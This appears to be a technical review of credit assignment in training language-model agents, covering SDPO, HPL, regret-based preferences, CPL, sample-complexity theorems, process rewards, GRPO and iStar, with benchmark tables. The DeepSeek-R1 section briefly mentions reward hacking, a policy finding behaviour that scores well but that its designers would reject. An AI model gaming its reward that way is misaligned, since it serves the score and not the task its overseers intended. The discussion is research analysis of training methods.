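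Pairs can pass the procedure's filter by luck. GPT-4o marked 1,202 turns as faulty, and 1,019 pairs (85%) survived the test that the best replay must beat the original. But even if the marked turns were harmless and all conversations were equally good on average, the best of five replays would beat the original about 83% of the time, ignoring ties. The survival rate is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o found real mistakes. A manual check is more reassuring. Three of the researchers reviewed 40 pairs and on average judged 27.3 of GPT-4o's markings correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 wrong. GPT-4o also served as a conversation partner and as the judge of the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning to suit GPT-4o.

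### Sub-tasks as the unit of comparison

In hierarchical preference learning (HPL), Gao and colleagues cut expert trajectories into groups of actions that ideally correspond to sub-tasks. For example, fetching an apple from the fridge means walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple, and none of these actions is worth much alone. They tried four ways of cutting: into three equal groups, into groups of three steps, at steps where the agent is unusually uncertain about its next action, and into sub-tasks that GPT-4o identifies from the transcript.

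For each expert group, the cloned agent starts from the same point and produces a rival group of the same length. The agent then finishes the task five times from the end of each group, and the group's value is the average final reward. In an illustration with three rollouts, the agent has just washed an apple that belongs in the fridge. It succeeds twice and fails once because it forgets to open the fridge, so the washing group has a value of 0.67.

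The training loss is the sum of a cloning loss and three DPO losses, one each on whole trajectories, continuations from single steps, and groups. A curriculum sorts the group comparisons into a three-by-three grid by group length and by the gap in value between winner and loser. Training begins with short groups and wide gaps, adds somewhat longer groups and narrower gaps, and ends with the full grid.

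Gao and colleagues used ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, in which an agent answers questions by querying a database. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three training runs, the results were:

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop reward | SQL reward | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert trajectories | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.93 |
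| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.47 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.82 |
| HPL, three equal groups | 78.3 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 69.6 | 65.20 |
| HPL, groups of three steps | 85.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 66.29 |
| HPL, cut by uncertainty | 83.1 | 83.3 | 62.8 | 69.2 | 66.93 |
| HPL, cut by GPT-4o | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.28 |

HPL's advantage is large on ALFWorld, which allows 30 turns, and small on the other two benchmarks, which allow 10. This is consistent with the idea that comparing sub-tasks helps especially with long tasks, but three benchmarks are too few to establish it.

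Removing the group loss hurt more than removing either of the other two DPO losses. HPL averaged 67.81 with the full curriculum and 65.30 without it, and the lower score is only about 1.5 points ahead of IPR. More than half of HPL's advantage over IPR may therefore come from the order of the training data, which neither ETO nor IPR controls in this way. HPL also has more data to learn from, because it uses step and trajectory comparisons as well as group comparisons. The group comparisons alone took about 200,000 model calls on ALFWorld.

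Gao and colleagues argue that groups reduce noise, but five rollouts after a group give no more precise an estimate than five after a single action, because the standard error depends only on the success rate p and the number of rollouts n. Groups help instead because a trajectory contains fewer groups than actions, so the same budget could allow more rollouts for each. The true gap between a good and a bad group is also probably wider than the gap between two actions. The curriculum's difficulty levels must still be rough, because their boundaries are 0.3 apart and an estimated gap can easily be off by that much.

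They also prove that suitably long groups give a much lower variance than whole trajectories or single steps, at the price of a small bias ε. The required length is

k = log( (1 − γ) ε / (2β R) ) / log γ, rounded up

where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward. With their β of 0.3, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and a bias of 0.1, k is 39, which is more turns than any of the tasks allows. With γ = 0.99 it is 637. Gao and colleagues themselves say that γ should be close to 1 for these tasks, so the theorem does not cover them, and the case for groups depends on the experiments.

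SDPO and the best version of HPL both add structured feedback from a stronger model to preference comparisons. Feedback such as "the mistake was at turn 3" gives more information than a verdict that conversation A beat conversation B. HPL depends less on the stronger model, since cutting trajectories by uncertainty needs no outside model and scores nearly as well, although GPT-4o also wrote the expert trajectories. The evidence comes from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on fairly short simulated tasks. It is unclear who would find the faulty turn for an agent that is already as capable as the best available judge.

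### Multi-level preferences in 2026

Researchers have continued to combine comparisons of whole attempts with comparisons of individual steps. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers questions by searching the web and running code. The agent attempts each question four times. The method scores each attempt for correctness, subtracts small penalties for extra turns and tool calls, and selects the best and worst attempts. It then matches states in these two attempts by the action taken, the tool used and the overlap in the agent's notes, and the loss compares the actions at each matched pair of states.

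On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.3% with trajectory DPO alone and 36.2% with the matched comparisons added. The score rose to 41.7% in a final version that gives less weight to comparisons the model already gets right. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for the same agent, reached 33.1%. Training allowed three turns per question and the tests allowed ten.

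The matched comparisons don't identify the decisive step, because each pair is labelled by which complete attempt won. A sensible search in a losing attempt is still treated as worse than its counterpart. But the loss does change. Trajectory DPO stops increasing the total margin once it is wide, even if one turn accounts for all of it, whereas separate comparisons keep increasing the margin on every matched turn.

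The improvement from 36.2% to 41.7% is harder to explain. Truong and colleagues report a β of 0.001. If that is the β in the loss, a comparison reaches 90% confidence only when the log-ratios differ by about 2,200, so nearly all comparisons would stay close to 50% and receive nearly the same weight.

*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) applies step-level DPO to written reasoning at two levels, a short description of each step and its detailed content. As in SDPO, a stronger model supplies the structure, here DeepSeek-V3, which divides the example solutions into steps and writes the descriptions. Reinforcement learning provides evidence that the turn is a natural unit. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a critic, a network trained to estimate how well an attempt is going, changes its estimate mainly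 between turns rather than within them.

### Reward or regret

Whether any of these losses is correct depends on whether people prefer the segment with more reward, as most work assumes, or the one with less regret, as Knox and colleagues propose. The two readings are

reward: P(1 beats 2) = σ( Σ r₁ − Σ r₂ )

regret: P(1 beats 2) = σ( regret₂ − regret₁ )

The regret of one action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the expected future reward if the agent acts optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the same quantity if it first takes action a. The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its actions. When the environment is deterministic, the intermediate values cancel and the segment's regret becomes V*(start) − ( Σ r + V*(end) ), where Σ r is the total reward in the segment.

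In the workshop example, suppose the best attainable result at some point is worth 0.7. In one segment, the agent pays a deposit for a bright room, which gives a reward of −0.1 and raises the best attainable future to 0.8. In the other, the agent rereads its notes, which gives a reward of 0, but other groups book the good rooms and the best attainable future falls to 0.4. The second segment ranks higher by reward (0 against −0.1), but the first ranks higher by regret (0 against 0.3, where lower is better). Most people would surely agree with the ranking by regret.

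This disagreement is extreme when reward comes only on reaching the goal, as in most of the agent benchmarks above. Two segments that stop short of the goal then contain equal reward, even if one approaches it and the other moves away from it, so the reward reading predicts indifference between them.

The reward reading also has a problem with tasks that an agent can end. If the agent loses 1 point at every step, its best plan is to finish quickly. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and its best plan is never to finish. No number of such comparisons can distinguish these two reward functions. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret do identify the best behaviour, given unlimited data.

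They tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who learned the rewards in dollars and practised driving a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid before watching it move and giving their preferences. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57 and the reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively. The regret model fits better, but both leave most of the variation unexplained.

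The readings differ more when chance affects the outcome. If an agent spends the workshop budget on lottery tickets and wins, the segment contains a lot of reward even though the decision was bad. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they judge. The reward reading remains attractive partly because it makes a reward function simpler to learn, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes.

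### Contrastive preference learning

The regret reading makes the plain DPO loss valid over many steps. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which introduced a method of the same name (CPL). The opposite of regret is the advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). For the best policy under a penalty for leaving the reference policy, it satisfies

A*(s, a) = β log( π*(a|s) / ρ(a|s) )

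Hejna and colleagues mainly use a version without a reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) writes it with one, as here. The equation is the same as the first line of the telescoping argument, because the reward plus the average value of the next state, minus the value of the current one, is the advantage. Substituting it into the regret model gives

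L = −log σ( β Σ γᵗ ℓ⁺ₜ − β Σ γᵗ ℓ⁻ₜ )

The normalising term Z does not appear, because the advantage measures each action against the value of its own state. The segments can therefore start in different states and differ in length, and the environment can be random. With γ = 1, the loss is the same as ETO's for whole trajectories and SDPO's for segments. For single actions from the same state, it is ordinary DPO. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if the preferences follow regret and there are unlimited data.

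A developer who wrongly assumes that people judge by reward may still get reasonable results. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake when people actually judge by regret. The "reward" that the model learns is then approximately the advantage. Hejna and colleagues show that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Looking one step ahead is then enough to choose the best action, because the advantage already includes the long-term consequences.

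This doesn't automatically validate ETO or SDPO, because their preferences come from final scores, and those include luck, which regret excludes. HPL comes closer to measuring regret, since it compares groups from the same starting point and averages several possible futures. But its rollouts measure how well the cloned agent would continue, whereas regret is measured against the best possible play.

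Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, using segments of 64 steps. They compared it mainly with a method that first learned a reward function and then ran reinforcement learning on it. CPL did better on five of the six tasks when given the robot's state directly. With camera images, it did better on four when each segment appeared in many comparisons, and the two methods were about equal when each segment appeared in only one. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast and needed about a quarter of the parameters. With limited data, it needed an extra term to keep the policy close to actions in the dataset, because many policies can fit the same comparisons equally well.

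CPL had mixed results with real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping robots, using 100 or 500 comparisons. It scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, against 88.6 for the best alternative, but only 48.3 on one walking dataset, against 76.6 for the best alternative. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking preferences may not have followed regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

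In the robot tasks, Hejna and colleagues computed synthetic preferences with a model they had already trained to succeed every time, so the preferences reflected which actions were good from any state. CPL can leave out reinforcement learning because its preferences already contain the results of planning. A human rater would also need to know which actions are good, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less able to recognise the best decisions in areas where they have less expertise.

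## How much one verdict on a long trajectory can reveal

Even with the right loss function, a long task may need far more verdicts than a short one. Theorists study this with a simple task in which an agent makes H choices in a row, each between two options, one of which is right. Its choices don't change what comes next, so the state is just the current step number. After the last choice, the agent receives one verdict on the whole trajectory. With H = 20, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible trajectories.

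Each verdict gives at most one bit, so finding the right option at all 20 steps takes at least 20 verdicts. The number needed can be much higher, depending on how the verdict combines the steps. In the workshop example, the attendees' satisfaction is roughly a sum over the steps, because good food partly makes up for a dull speaker. Keeping to the budget is closer to all-or-nothing, because one reckless payment breaks the limit however careful the other steps were.

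### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

Most of the theory concerns offline learning, where the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try anything itself. It can then learn good behaviour only if the data contain that behaviour somewhere. Coverage coefficients measure this by comparing the policy π that the learner is aiming for with the policy μ that produced the data:

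C_step = the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of P(π reaches s and takes a) / P(μ reaches s and takes a)

C_traj = the largest value, over all trajectories, of P(trajectory under π) / P(trajectory under μ)

C_step and C_traj are technically called state-action concentrability and trajectory concentrability. Suppose μ chooses by flipping a coin at every step of the chain. The best policy takes the right option with probability 1 and μ does so with probability 1/2, so C_step is 2. But μ produces the one perfect trajectory with probability 2⁻²⁰, so C_traj is 1,048,576. In 1,000 random attempts, each right choice appears about 500 times, while the perfect trajectory has about a 0.1% chance of appearing even once. Each extra step doubles C_traj and leaves C_step unchanged.

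### When step rewards add up

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that good coverage of steps is enough if the trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards. Their procedure is simple:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves. On the first half, fit a reward function for single steps, so that its sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible.
2. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
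3. Run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm that expects step rewards.

With totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of a policy by at most about

H^(3/2) · √( C_step · log(N/δ) / n )

where n is the number of trajectories, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance of failure. So outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in H.

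The difficult part of the proof is that errors can cancel. A fitted reward may be 0.1 too high at step 3 and 0.1 too low at step 9, and a new policy might then encounter the first error but not the second. Jia and colleagues use the Markov property to rule out large errors of this kind. What happens after a state doesn't depend on the route into it, so if the accumulated error varied a lot between routes, later errors could not cancel all of it, and the totals would fit badly. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for all routes into any state that is common in the data. The new policy reaches the rarer states at most C_step times as often as they appear in the data.

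On the chain, half of the random attempts take the first option at step 3 and half take the second, while the other 19 choices average out. The difference between the two groups' average totals is the value of the choice at step 3.

The theorem extends to preference comparisons and to DPO, but under conditions that exclude many language agents. For DPO, the environment must be deterministic. The error bound also contains a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. Since errors shrink with the square root of the data, this factor alone multiplies the required comparisons by about 55 when V = 1 and 490 million when V = 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater nearly always prefers an attempt that is much better, so the verdict reveals little about the size of the gap. Finally, the state of a language model writing token by token is the whole text so far, so covering the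 last state means covering the entire trajectory, and the two coefficients are equal. Jia and colleagues note this and suggest robotics as a better fit. The agents trained with ETO and DMPO also have their full history as their state, so the theorem is of little use for them.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives more precise bounds on how many trajectories learning from outcome labels requires. Each step reward now lies between 0 and 1, so the total over H steps lies between 0 and H, and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy's expected total. When C_step is constant, order H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary and sufficient with outcome labels, while the lower bound with step labels is of order H³/ε².

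The fourth power comes from a noisy version of the chain. The right option at each step is worth slightly more than the wrong one, by Δ. The label is either H or 0, with probabilities that make it correct on average, so its standard deviation is about H/2. The difference between the average labels of the two halves of the data, compared as above, then has a standard error of about H/√n. If Δ is no larger than this, the learner can do little better than guess. It may lose about H/√n at each of H steps, or H²/√n in total. Setting this total equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε².

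Lengthening a task from 20 steps to 40 therefore multiplies the requirement by 16, while the bound for step labels grows by a factor of 8. These growth rates don't give usable totals, because the constant in the lower bound is about one in a million, too small to give a meaningful minimum for 20 steps. The bounds also match only if we ignore logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. On the chain, that number grows exponentially with H, so its logarithm grows linearly. Much of the requirement comes from noise in the labels. If the labels were exact totals, about 20 random attempts would usually settle every choice, because each total is a linear equation in the unknown step rewards.

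For preference comparisons, Ren and Xie obtain the same leading rate, multiplied by constants of the preference model that also depend on the horizon. With totals from 0 to 20 and the standard Bradley–Terry formula, these constants multiply the number of comparisons in the guarantee by nearly a billion. This figure is pessimistic because it comes from pairs in which one attempt is 20 points better than the other, and most pairs are much closer and so more informative.

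### When every step must be right

Now suppose the verdict is 1 if all 20 choices are right and 0 otherwise. C_step is still 2, but Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories may have to grow like 2^H. For any learner, there is some right sequence for which the expected shortfall is at least

¼ · ( 1 − n · 2^(1−H) )

The best policy always succeeds, so a policy with a shortfall of 1/8 succeeds 7/8 of the time. With H = 20 and n = 2¹⁸ = 262,144, the formula gives a shortfall of exactly 1/8, so a learner needs at least 262,144 trajectories to reach that success rate.

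The proof compares two possible right sequences. The data can distinguish them only if one of the n random attempts matches one of the two. The probability of this is at most n · 2 · 2⁻²⁰, or one half here. Otherwise every label is 0 in both cases and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess at even one step caps its success rate at 1/2.

The bound understates how many attempts the learner needs. If the right sequence is random, 262,144 attempts have only a 22% chance of including it, and reducing the expected shortfall to 1/8 takes about 2.2 million attempts. Nearly every verdict is a failure that the learner could have predicted, so a verdict carries on average about 0.00002 bits instead of one. Comparisons don't help, since two failed attempts are equally bad. If each step were marked, a single attempt would reveal the whole sequence.

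Ren and Xie also introduce a coefficient for how much information about the steps an outcome retains. It divides the average squared difference between two candidate sets of step rewards by the average squared difference between the outcomes they predict. For the all-or-nothing chain, two candidates that disagree about one step predict different step rewards in every trajectory but different outcomes in only 2 of the 1,048,576 possible trajectories, so the coefficient is at least 524,288. Learning needs only polynomially many trajectories if this coefficient and a related one stay moderate and the learner knows the rule that combines the steps.

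Real tasks are usually easier than the chain, because several sequences may work and an agent can often correct a mistake. If only 10 of the 20 choices mattered, one random attempt in 1,024 would succeed. Demonstrations help even more, because one expert trajectory contains the entire answer. ETO and DMPO used expert trajectories as winners, so neither method depended on finding a first success by chance.

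### An exponential gap in two steps

A long horizon isn't the only way for an outcome to hide information. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a task with only two steps in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Here the agent learns online, which means that it gathers its own data. It first picks a direction a from a large set of directions in d-dimensional space, one of which, v, is the right one. The second action has no effect. The rewards are

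r₁ = ⅓ ( bonus + a·v + 1 )

r₂ = ⅓ ( 1 − a·v )

where a·v measures how closely the chosen direction agrees with v, and the bonus is positive only if a is exactly v. An agent that sees r₂ separately can play a game of hot and cold, and it needs only order d²/ε² attempts. In the total, the two a·v terms cancel, leaving ⅔ plus a third of the bonus. The agent then has to try directions one after another, and their number can grow exponentially with d. In one version of the construction, there are about 640 million of them when d = 100.

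An agent that gathers its own data can also get stuck on a wrong explanation of its results. In another example from Chen and colleagues, step 1 always gives a reward of 0.20, and at step 2 option A gives 0.20 and option B gives 0.19. An agent that has only tried B has seen totals of 0.39. These totals also fit a theory in which step 1 gives nothing, A gives 0.38 and B gives 0.39. If the agent plans using this theory, it keeps choosing B and never sees the total of 0.40 that would refute it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting rewards and planning together, favouring optimistic explanations, which leads the agent to try A.

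### Why the results do not conflict

The equivalence theorem requires a sum of step rewards and good coverage, and each exponential example violates one of these conditions. In the all-or-nothing chain, the outcome is not a sum of rewards that depend only on the step number and the option. It becomes such a sum if the state includes all earlier choices and the last step gives a reward of 1 for completing the right sequence. The theorem of Jia and colleagues then applies, but a coin-flipping policy reaches the winning state and action with probability 2⁻²⁰, so C_step is 1,048,576.

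In the two-step task the outcome is a sum, but no dataset of moderate size covers every direction well. Chen and colleagues prove that online learning from outcomes takes order C·H³/ε² attempts, ignoring factors for the complexity of the candidate functions, where C is the step coverage of the best possible dataset. C is at least the number of directions, so their guarantee is exponential in d here. Step rewards let the agent extrapolate from a few directions to the rest, but adding the two rewards together destroys the pattern this relies on.

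The positive results also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates and that labels are correct on average, or that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to total reward. A rater who misjudges what an action will lead to violates these assumptions, and more data from the same rater may not correct the error. The results concern how many trajectories a learner needs, not how much computation. The negative results are for worst cases in which the steps have nothing in common, so learning the first ten choices doesn't help with the eleventh. A pretrained language model starts with more knowledge than these cases assume.

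### What a competent starting model changes

The exponential number for the all-or-nothing chain depends on the data coming from coin flips. If a model is right with probability p at each step, independently, it completes all H steps with probability p^H, and the trajectory coverage of the best policy is 1/p^H. This is also the average number of attempts per success:

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Attempts per success, 20 steps | Attempts per success, 100 steps |
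|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | about 1 million | about 10³⁰ |
| 70% | 0.08% | about 1,250 | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

At 90% reliability per step, most attempts fail, but successes are common enough to learn from. Every successful attempt takes the right option at any given step, compared with 89% of failed attempts. This modest difference is detectable with enough comparisons, so comparing whole trajectories can work even though it penalises many good steps in losing attempts. At 100 steps, the same reliability is no longer enough, so a better starting model only increases the task length at which the method fails.

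Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a related result in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* for simplified language models in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of reward queries needed grows roughly with 1/α. If the starting model does no better than chance, this number can grow exponentially with response length. Giving rewards after each token removes this exponential dependence.

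*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that support this. Researchers fine-tuned models to be more or less likely to produce a target quotation, then trained them with a reward only for the full quotation. The models that were already likely to produce it learned quickly, and the others failed completely.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much initial success reinforcement learning needs. They trained small language models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works, but the best response to repeated failures is to switch to another one. They then applied GRPO, where a group of attempts can teach switching only if at least one of them switches and succeeds. The expected number of such groups, calculated from the starting model, predicted which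 of 400 training runs would learn to switch. A run had an even chance of learning at about 35 expected groups and a 90% chance at about 80. When the pretraining data contained the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no run learned it with the normal amount of training, but 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times as much.

The threshold varies with the model and the training settings, but it gives a rough idea of how many groups of attempts the chain would need. With eight attempts per group, getting 35 successful groups would take about 54 groups if each step is 90% reliable and 4.6 million if each step is 50% reliable.

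Another way to make successes common is to start with shorter tasks. *h1* (2025) proves, in a simplified model, that when an agent trains directly on the full task with outcome rewards, the training signal shrinks exponentially with the horizon. Gradually lengthening the task reduces the required data to a polynomial amount, much as a reward at every step would. On the chain, 20 short attempts would be enough. The agent tries one option at step 1 and, whether the attempt succeeds or fails, the verdict reveals the right first choice, which the agent then uses in a two-step task. But someone has to be able to judge the shortened tasks, and a verdict on the first two steps of a task is a form of step reward.

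## Rewards for intermediate steps in mathematics and agent tasks

Researchers first tried step rewards for language models on school mathematics, because a written solution consists of lines that a person can check one at a time. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Annotators read solutions written by the model and marked the first line with a major mistake. One reward model learned from these marks, and another only from whether the final answer was right.

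Step feedback and outcome feedback led to similar numbers of right answers. Avoiding faulty reasoning behind those answers required either step labels or a reward model that approximated them. A reward model trained on final answers approximated them fairly well. The best systems reduced wrong answers to 12.7%, from a previous best of 16.8%. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

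Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers judged 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. The resulting reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score a solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem gave the correct answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% using a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% taking the most common answer. The two reward models learned from different data, but smaller experiments with matched data also favoured step labels. The researchers used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

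*Math-Shepherd* (2024), by Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, replaced human labellers with rollouts, in which a second model finishes the solution eight times from each step. The step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with these step rewards raised its score from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training it with a reward model for final answers instead gave scores of 81.8% and 31.3%. The automatic labels are rough. If the second model has a 10% chance of finishing correctly from a sound step, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail and the step is labelled bad.

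### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) went back to outcome rewards, using simple rules to check whether the final answer was right and in the required format. Trained with this reward alone, without first imitating worked solutions, a model called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

Guo and colleagues had also tried step-reward models but dropped them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling does not scale. A learned reward model can also lead to reward hacking, where the policy finds behaviour that scores well but that the designer would reject, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation. They still consider such models useful for ranking finished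 answers or guiding a search. Their objections concern the difficulty of training a reliable judge and the computation required, so whether accurate step credit would help remains open.

R1's training algorithm was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each attempt in a group, it computes an advantage:

A = ( score − average score of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's scores

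Suppose an agent organises the workshop four times and only the first attempt succeeds. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training makes everything the agent wrote in the first attempt more likely, with a weight of 1.5, and everything it wrote in the other three less likely, with a weight of 0.5.

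GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit because its only baseline is the group's average result from the start of the task. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as uniformly reinforcing or penalising every decision. To judge step 7 separately, GRPO would need the average result from the situation at step 7, but by then the four attempts have usually reached four different situations.

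Giving every step in an attempt the same score can still favour the better choice on average. Suppose attempts 1 and 2 book the bright room, attempts 3 and 4 book the windowless one, and attempt 2 fails only because the agent overspends at step 15. Across the group, booking the bright room receives a total of 1.5 − 0.5 = +1.0, and booking the windowless room receives −1.0. But within attempt 2, the sensible booking and the overspending both receive −0.5. If all four attempts fail, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

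Length can distort the credit further because many systems store each turn of an attempt as a separate training example. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) compare two ALFWorld attempts, a success in 14 turns and a failure in 50. Averaging over turns rather than attempts gives a mean score of 0.22 instead of the correct 0.5. The failure also contains 79.5% of the tokens, so it dominates the update. Their method counts each outcome once and gives each attempt equal weight. It raised success on ALFWorld from 73.4% to 82.8% with a small model and from 74.2% to 81.2% with a larger one. On WebShop, where failures are not much longer than successes, the larger model's success rate fell from 64.8% to 57.0%. These results come from single training runs, so the sizes of the gains and the drop are uncertain.

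### Why an advantage can serve as a step reward

Even a perfectly computed step reward can also make things worse. Two natural candidates for the reward are Q(s, a) and the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Both are defined as in the regret model, except that the agent continues with some policy μ instead of the best one. Rollout labels such as those in *Math-Shepherd* estimate Q, where μ is the model that finishes the solutions. Jia and colleagues prove that if the step reward is the advantage of any policy μ, maximising its sum over the steps also maximises the true reward. They give a two-step counterexample to show that this doesn't hold for Q.

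In terms of the workshop, suppose an agent chooses a large hall or a small room and then one of two programmes. In the large hall the better programme yields 1 and the worse one 0. In the small room they yield 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ takes the large hall and always picks the worse programme. For each plan, the step rewards add up as follows:

| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
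|---|---|---|---|
| Large hall, better programme | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Large hall, worse programme | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Small room, better programme | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Small room, worse programme | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q takes the small room and loses a third of the achievable reward. The Q-value of the small room already includes what μ would earn from the programme, and the Q-value of the second step counts it again. Advantages avoid this double counting because the intermediate values cancel, as in the telescoping argument. Their sum equals the true total minus the starting value V, which is the same for every plan. If chance affects the task, the equality holds on average.

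The theorem also covers estimated advantages, but its guarantee is weak unless the estimates are very accurate. The shortfall is at most 2H times the typical error times the square root of a coverage coefficient, plus any shortfall from imperfect optimisation. With H = 20 steps, a coefficient of 2 and a typical error of 0.01, the first term alone allows a shortfall of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

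A sound reward can still be uninformative. If μ fails from nearly every state, nearly every advantage before the end is zero, and the step reward is hardly better than an outcome reward, so the choice of μ matters. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues trained models on mathematics with estimated advantages from a suitably chosen policy. Compared with using a reward model for final answers, this needed five to six times fewer samples and raised accuracy by more than six percentage points.

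### Step rewards from comparisons of whole attempts

Rollouts from every step are expensive, and human labels more so. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid both by extracting step rewards from comparisons of whole attempts. Each round of their method, iStar, works roughly like this:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and a checker or a judge model scores the outcomes.
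2. Attempts above a threshold become winners and the others losers.
3. A second model trains on these pairs with the plain trajectory DPO loss that ETO uses. The reference policy is the latest snapshot of the agent.
4. The reward for each turn is β log( φ(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ) ), where φ is the second model, π the snapshot, and β is 0.05.
5. The agent trains on the sum of two advantages, the usual one for the whole attempt and one for the turn, which is the turn's reward relative to all other turns in the group.

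DPO supplies the step rewards here, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent. Liu and colleagues justify the loss by showing that it is a Bradley–Terry model with a reward for each turn. The telescoping argument gives a stronger reason to trust these rewards. If the environment is deterministic and the second model fits the comparisons perfectly, the log-ratio at each turn is an advantage, which is the kind of step reward that Jia and colleagues prove sound. With limited data, the division of credit among turns is less certain, because each comparison constrains only the total rewards of the attempts. If an agent checks the budget in exactly the attempts where it books early, no comparison can show which habit helped.

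The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a version of Sokoban with images, in which many mistakes are irreversible. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in exactly the same state. Success rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
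|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

iStar's advantage on VisualSokoban is clear. On WebShop, it leads GiGPO by 2.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Each figure is the best score during training, which inflates every method's result.

iStar also works on SOTOPIA's open-ended conversations, where GiGPO fails because two conversations almost never reach the same state. The improvements there are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Liu and colleagues report gains of 14% and 48% in hard scenarios, but these are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. The goal score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, or by about 2% and 7%.

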